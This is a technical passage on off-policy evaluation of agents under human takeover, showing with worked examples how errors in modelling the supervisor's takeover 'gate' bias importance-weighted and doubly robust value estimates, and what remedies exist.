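An estimated gate is never exactly right, so the mixture policy b̂ that we compute from it differs from the true b, and every importance weight has the wrong denominator. Some of these errors barely change the value estimate, while others make it useless within a few dozen steps.

### The bias formula

For a single step, the weight is target/b̂, but the log still produces actions with probability b. The expected estimate is therefore

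Σₐ b(a | s) · [target(a | s) / b̂(a | s)] · r(s, a) = Σₐ target(a | s) · [b(a | s) / b̂(a | s)] · r(s, a)

With a correct gate, the ratio b/b̂ is 1 and the right-hand side is the target policy's value. Subtracting that value leaves the bias. For a whole trajectory with return R, the ratios multiply:

bias = E_target[R · (Πₖ b(aₖ | sₖ) / b̂(aₖ | sₖ) − 1)]

*More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) proves this formula for a b̂ fitted on separate data. The average is over the trajectories the target policy would produce, so errors in b̂ for actions the target never takes don't add bias. If b̂ is too low for an action the target does take, that action's reward gets too much weight.

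Suppose we estimate the state-only gate at the crossing as 0.30 instead of 0.25. Then b̂(go) is 0.62 instead of 0.65, so each "go" counts 0.65/0.62 = 1.05 times as much as it should, and each "wait" counts 0.35/0.38 = 0.92 times as much as it should. This raises the estimated value of the agent alone from 0.88 to 0.91.

That small error compounds. The importance weights average 1.023 instead of the correct 1, so over a trip with 100 such crossings their product averages about 10 instead of 1. In general, a consistent 2% error per step changes the product over 100 steps by a factor of 1.02¹⁰⁰ = 7.2 if the weights are too high, or 0.14 if they are too low.

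Random errors centred on the right answer largely cancel in the average, though they make the estimate noisier. Gate errors are usually systematic, so they don't cancel this way. For example, a model that underestimates how often people take over in heavy traffic does so at every busy crossing of the trip.

### How large the bias can get

Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, bound the damage. If rewards are never negative and the relative error in b̂ is at most δ for every state and action, then over H steps the bias is at most

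max{(1/(1 − δ))ᴴ − 1, 1 − (1/(1 + δ))ᴴ} · v

where v is the target policy's true value. With δ = 0.02 and H = 100, the estimate could be 7.5 times the true value or 14% of it. To guarantee a bias below 10% over 100 steps, δ would have to be less than 0.1%, which is far more precise than any gate model fitted to people so far.

A simple example reaches this worst case. A robot makes a sequence of left or right turns and receives a reward of 1 only if it takes the route where every turn is left. The behaviour policy turns left half the time, and the target policy always does. If b̂ gives the probability of turning left as 0.49 instead of 0.50 at each turn along that route, the expected estimate after 100 turns is 0.98⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.5, but the true value is 1.

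A simple check for such errors is whether the average weight in the log is close to 1, as it should be. A clear departure means that b̂ is wrong, but an average near 1 does not show that b̂ is right. For example, a model that assumes there were no takeovers sets b̂ equal to π, so every weight for the agent alone is exactly 1, and the "corrected" estimate is just the average of the logged rewards.

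Normalising the weights removes the part of the error that is common to all trajectories but leaves the error in their relative weights. With the gate of 0.30, the normalised estimate converges to the value of a policy that goes 82% of the time instead of 80%. That value is 0.89 per crossing, regardless of how many crossings the trip has. The estimate may need a very large log to converge, because the products of the weights still vary widely.

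### A veto gate modelled as state-only

Suppose the operator reacts to proposals, but we fit a gate that depends only on the state. We get the overall takeover rate G(s) and the human policy right. The mixture policy is still wrong, by

b(a | s) − b̂(a | s) = π(a | s) · (G(s) − I(s, a))

The model therefore predicts too many executions of any action that the operator rejects more often than average, and too few of the others. At the crossing, b̂(go) is 0.56 when the truth is 0.48. The estimated value of the agent alone is

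0.48 × (0.8/0.56) × 1 + 0.52 × (0.2/0.44) × 0.4 = 0.78

instead of 0.88. The estimate is too low because the operator vetoes the action that pays more, and the model gives that action too little weight. A supervisor with better judgement would produce the opposite error. If "go" had a reward of −1, the agent would be worth −0.72 and the same wrong gate would put it at −0.59. Ignoring the veto hides some of the harm that the vetoed actions would have done.

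The average weight here is 0.92. In a log of 1,000 crossings, chance would typically move the average by about 0.015, so the check would easily catch this mistake.

The effect of the mistake over a longer trip depends on how we apply the weights. Suppose a trip has ten such crossings, and the robot's actions at one don't affect the next. The agent's value without human takeovers is then 8.8 per trip.

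| How the weights enter | Estimate for the trip |
|---|---|
| Product of all ten weights, applied to the total return | 3.8 |
| Each reward multiplied by the weights up to that crossing | 5.6 |
| Each reward multiplied by its own crossing's weight only | 7.8 |
| Product of all ten weights, normalised, in a very large log | 8.5 |

All four use the same wrong gate. The third can be used only because the crossings are independent. In most tasks, earlier actions change which states come up later, and the weights have to account for that.

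To correct this, we can record the proposals and fit a rejection probability for each. Where states recur often, we can also count the executed actions, which gives b(go) = 0.48 directly. The reverse mistake, fitting a veto gate to an operator who ignores the proposals, is much less serious. The fitted rejection probabilities come out roughly equal, and the only drawback is that we have to estimate more numbers from the same takeovers.

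### A history gate modelled as state-only

A gate model can be right on average at every step and still give badly wrong value estimates. In a two-step example with actions 0 and 1, the agent always chooses 1 and the operator always chooses 0. Each controls the first step half the time, and whoever controls it keeps control for the second step with probability 0.8. Each action therefore has probability 0.5 at each step, but the second action repeats the first 80% of the time.

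We want to evaluate a new policy that chooses action 1 with probability 0.8 at each step, whatever happened before. If action 1 earns a reward of 1, the expected reward at the second step is 0.80.

A state-only model correctly gives each action a probability of 0.5. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for action 1 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for action 0. The sequence 1, 1 makes up 40% of the log and the sequence 0, 1 makes up 10%, so multiplying the weights gives

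0.4 × 1.6 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.09

That is impossible, since an average of 0s and 1s can't exceed 1. The error comes from treating the two steps as independent. The model assigns the sequence 1, 1 a probability of one quarter, so it scales up a sequence that appears in the log more often than that. Normalising lowers the estimate to 0.89, which is still too high.

Two other calculations give the right answer. One uses the history, so that the second step's denominator is 0.8 for a repeated action and 0.2 for a changed one:

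0.4 × 1.6 × (0.8/0.8) + 0.1 × 0.4 × (0.8/0.2) = 0.80

The other uses the second step's weight alone, which gives 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.80.

The same thing happens at the kerb, with the operator who takes over with probability 0.1 per step and hands back with probability 0.3. Dividing by 0.65 for "go" is correct for any single step, but the average product of the weights, which should be 1, is 1.02 after two steps and about 22 after 100. Including the previous controller in the state fixes this.

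More data won't remove the bias if the gate model leaves out persistence. The convergence proof of Hanna and colleagues requires a model that can represent the true behaviour policy, and no state-only policy can represent persistence. Their estimator can also take the last few states and actions as inputs. That would be enough in the two-step case, where we can tell from the last action who was in control. In most logs, the agent and the human often choose the same action, so the recorded flag is a better indicator of who was in control.

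A longer history increases the small-sample bias that Zhou and colleagues found. Their bound on this bias grows with the number of past steps in the model, and exponentially with trajectory length. They suggest choosing the history length by weighing the estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories. Their analysis assumes that the true policy depends only on the current state, so history is an optional way to reduce variance. With a persistent gate, however, the model needs enough history to predict who will be in control, even if a shorter history would give an estimate with lower variance.

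### Why one-step value learning survives

Methods that learn action values one step at a time, such as virtual Sarsa, avoid this problem. In a fully observed Markov environment, a history gate changes how often each state-action pair occurs in the log, but not the probabilities of the reward and next state that follow it.

In the two-step example, such a method learns that action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives 0. It then averages these rewards, weighted by the target policy's probabilities, to get 0.80 without having to model the persistence of control.

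This protection requires full observation. If drivers grow impatient when the robot hesitates, and the state doesn't include how long the robot has waited, the history predicts both the takeover and what the traffic does next. The learned values then mix situations that look the same in the log. The protection also weakens if the method uses several logged steps in each update, because the later actions in those steps come from the mixture policy and need weights again.

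Zhou and colleagues describe a compromise called marginalised importance sampling, which weights states and actions. Each weight is how often the target policy would visit a state and take an action at a given step, divided by how often this happens in the log. Using the second step's weight alone was a simple case of this. The weight covers only one step, so persistence can't make it compound. The method requires estimating how often the target policy would visit each state, which is difficult.

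These alternatives are attractive even when the gate model is perfect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the "curse of horizon", in which the data needed for trajectory weighting grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the logged policy chooses between two actions at random and the target policy always picks the same action in a given state. A fairly large log contains good information about every action, but only about one 20-step trajectory in a million matches the target policy at every step, and the rest get zero weight.

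*Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that fitted Q-evaluation, a standard one-step learning method, can be badly biased where the log covers few of the relevant states and actions. In a takeover log, these are the situations where the human nearly always steps in. The method still estimates their values by extrapolating from situations that the agent was allowed to handle.

### Reaction delay

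People take time to react, so a takeover often comes one or more steps after the action that caused it. Suppose that at each step the operator takes over with probability 0.5 if the robot proposed "go" one step earlier, and never otherwise. The robot proposes "go" with probability 0.8, independently at each step.

A veto model that matches each takeover with the current proposal gives a rejection rate of 40% for both "go" and "wait" proposals, so it misses the operator's preference. For a new agent that proposes "go" half the time, this model predicts takeovers on 40% of steps and a supervised value of 0.63. The true figures are 25% and 0.66.

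The problem is worse if the agent tends to correct itself. If a robot always waited after a "go", the operator would appear to object only to waiting.

Because of this delay, Li and colleagues vary the cost of a takeover in HACO with the angle between the agent's action and the human's, instead of using a fixed cost. The cost is 1 minus the cosine of that angle, with each action treated as a vector of steering and acceleration. It is almost zero when the agent is already correcting itself in roughly the way the human does.

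With a fixed cost of 1, the car never left its starting point. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a fixed cost of 1 is also larger than the cosine cost whenever the two actions point in broadly the same direction, and without a reward from the task, standing still is a safe way to avoid the cost. A cleaner test would change only the timing of the cost, not its size.

For value estimation, the remedy is to include the last few proposals and states in the gate model, and to use held-out data to choose how far back to look. Teegavarapu and colleagues similarly tried every window from 1 to 32 steps for their progress rule. Such a window doesn't distinguish an operator who reacts slowly from one who sees the problem at once but waits to find out whether the robot recovers. The mixture policy is the same in both cases, so the distinction matters only if we want to know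 which action to blame.

### Supervisors who differ

We can use one average takeover probability for two operators who see the same traffic if we weight each step separately, but not if we weight a whole trip, because the same person usually supervises all of it.

Suppose half of the trips have an operator who takes over at 5% of crossings and the other half have one who takes over at 45%. Both operators go 20% of the time once in control. The pooled gate is 0.25 and the pooled b(go) is 0.65, so the estimate for a single crossing is 0.88, which is correct. For a trip with ten crossings, multiplying the pooled weights gives 11.7 instead of 8.8. Trips with the operator who rarely takes over contain long runs of "go", and the pooled model underestimates the probability of these runs, so it gives them too much weight.

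This is the same as the history error, except that it involves the operator's identity instead of the previous controller. Normalising the weights reduces the estimate to 9.1. Giving each operator a separate gate removes the error but leaves fewer takeovers to fit each gate. A reasonable compromise is to use the same form of model for all operators and fit each operator's rates separately. All eight participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study shared a pattern of stalled progress, which supports a common form but doesn't show that they took over equally often.

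The same person can take over in different styles. Li and colleagues asked people to try two with HACO, frequent short takeovers and rare long ones. Agents trained with the rare, long takeovers succeeded in 40% of tests, about half the rate of the full method. A log that mixes the two styles should record which one was in use.

### What doubly robust estimators protect against

A doubly robust estimator weights only the errors of a prediction, like the estimator of Kallus and colleagues. Over a whole trajectory, the prediction comes from a learned value model, Q̂. Let W(t) be the product of the weights up to and including step t, and V̂(s) the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions. The estimate is the average over the log of

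Σₜ γᵗ · [W(t) · (rₜ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)) + W(t − 1) · V̂(sₜ)]

with W = 1 before the first step.

Farajtabar and colleagues show that the bias of this estimator is a sum over steps. Each term is the product of the accumulated ratio b/b̂ from earlier steps, the error 1 − b/b̂ at the current step, and the error Q̂ − Q in the value model. If either the gate model or the value model is exactly right, every term is zero.

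In the crossing example, suppose the veto gate is wrongly modelled as depending only on the state, and the reward model predicts a reward of 0.9 for "go" instead of 1. The weights alone give a value estimate of 0.78, and the reward model alone gives 0.80. Combining them gives 0.87, close to the true 0.88, because the bias is then a product of two modest errors. A correct value model would also remove the bias in the two-step example, because the average prediction error would be zero after any history.

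*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests half of this guarantee in a simulation with 1,000 samples. When the outcome model left out an important term, the estimate from that model alone had a bias of −0.072, while the doubly robust estimate had a bias of 0.002. The simulation used the true action probabilities throughout, so it doesn't show what a wrong gate would do.

Over long trajectories, the accumulated ratio can make the doubly robust estimator worse than the value model alone. Suppose b/b̂ is 1.02 at each of 100 steps, the value model is too high by the same amount Δ at every step, and there is no discounting. The value model alone would be wrong by Δ, while the doubly robust estimator would be wrong by (1.02¹⁰⁰ − 1) · Δ ≈ 6.2Δ in the opposite direction. With these errors, the doubly robust estimator is worse on any trajectory of more than about 35 steps.

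Variance can make value estimates just as inaccurate, even if the gate model is correct. Liu and colleagues evaluated policies that balance a pole on a moving cart, and gave the weighting methods the true behaviour policy. With episodes of about 23 steps, adding the doubly robust correction to an ordinary learned model cut the typical error from 0.13 to 0.02. With about 190 steps, the correction raised the error from 0.75 to 1.79. Importance weighting without a model had an error of 194.

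The guarantee doesn't cover some problems, such as hidden confounding. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* stresses that such methods don't remove it by themselves. In the example with the unrecorded pedestrian, the weights and a reward model fitted to the log both give an estimate of 0.56, but the true value is 0.08.

The guarantee also does not cover a wrong gate in the target policy. When we estimate how a new agent would perform under the same supervisor, the gate is part of the policy we are evaluating. Replacing the veto operator with a fixed gate of 0.4 gives the wrong supervised value even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, because the result is the agent's value under a different supervisor.

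### When a wrong gate generates the data

Researchers also use gate models to simulate supervisors, because training robots with real people is slow. A wrong gate then produces the wrong data rather than distorting any weights, and this can change which learning method looks best.

Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods under three simulated gates. Only the progress rule gave the same ranking as training with four human supervisors. The human ranking was based on final success rates in 48 training runs on two tasks, lifting an object and moving a can.

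A perfect match among six methods has a probability of 1 in 720 if the order is random, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the six methods are not very different. Two are versions of the researchers' own method, Q-OIL, and a third is Q-OIL with its takeover bonus set to zero. Methods with similar success rates could also swap places if the experiment were repeated, and a single swap between neighbours would lower the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94.

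The simulated supervisor's corrections also affected the results. They came from a partly trained policy that succeeded about 50–70% of the time, to imitate people's mistakes. With perfect corrections instead, most methods reached a high success rate and HG-DAgger became competitive. A realistic gate with an unrealistic human policy could therefore still produce the wrong ranking of methods.

The match is also weak evidence about whether the progress rule would give good importance weights, since most of the takeovers the rule predicts don't happen. A simulator can preserve the ranking of the methods if it puts takeovers in roughly the right kinds of situation, but importance weights need the right probability at each step, and errors in those probabilities multiply across steps.

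### Errors and remedies

The directions in the table assume positive rewards and, unless it says otherwise, weights that haven't been normalised.

| Error | Direction of the bias | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| b̂ too low for the actions the target prefers | Too high, and growing exponentially with the number of steps | Check that the weights average 1; normalise them; use one-step value learning |
| b̂ too high for those actions | Too low, shrinking towards zero over many steps | The same |
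| Veto gate modelled as state-only | Vetoed actions count too little: 0.78 instead of 0.88 at the crossing; with normalised weights, too high if those actions pay less | Record proposals and fit a rejection probability for each, or count executed actions |
| Persistent control modelled as state-only | None for a single step; too high over several steps in the examples here | Add the previous controller to the state, or use one-step value learning if the state is fully observed |
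| Reaction delay ignored | No fixed direction; the blame moves to a later action | Include recent proposals and states in the gate model |
| Different supervisors pooled | None for a single step if they see the same situations; too high over a trip in the example here | Fit a gate for each supervisor, or share its form and fit the rates separately |
| Gate and value model both wrong | Depends on the signs of both errors | Improve either one; keep trajectories short |
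| Wrong gate in a simulator | No fixed direction; the ranking of methods can change | Fit the gate and the corrections to real takeovers, and compare some rankings with real supervisors |
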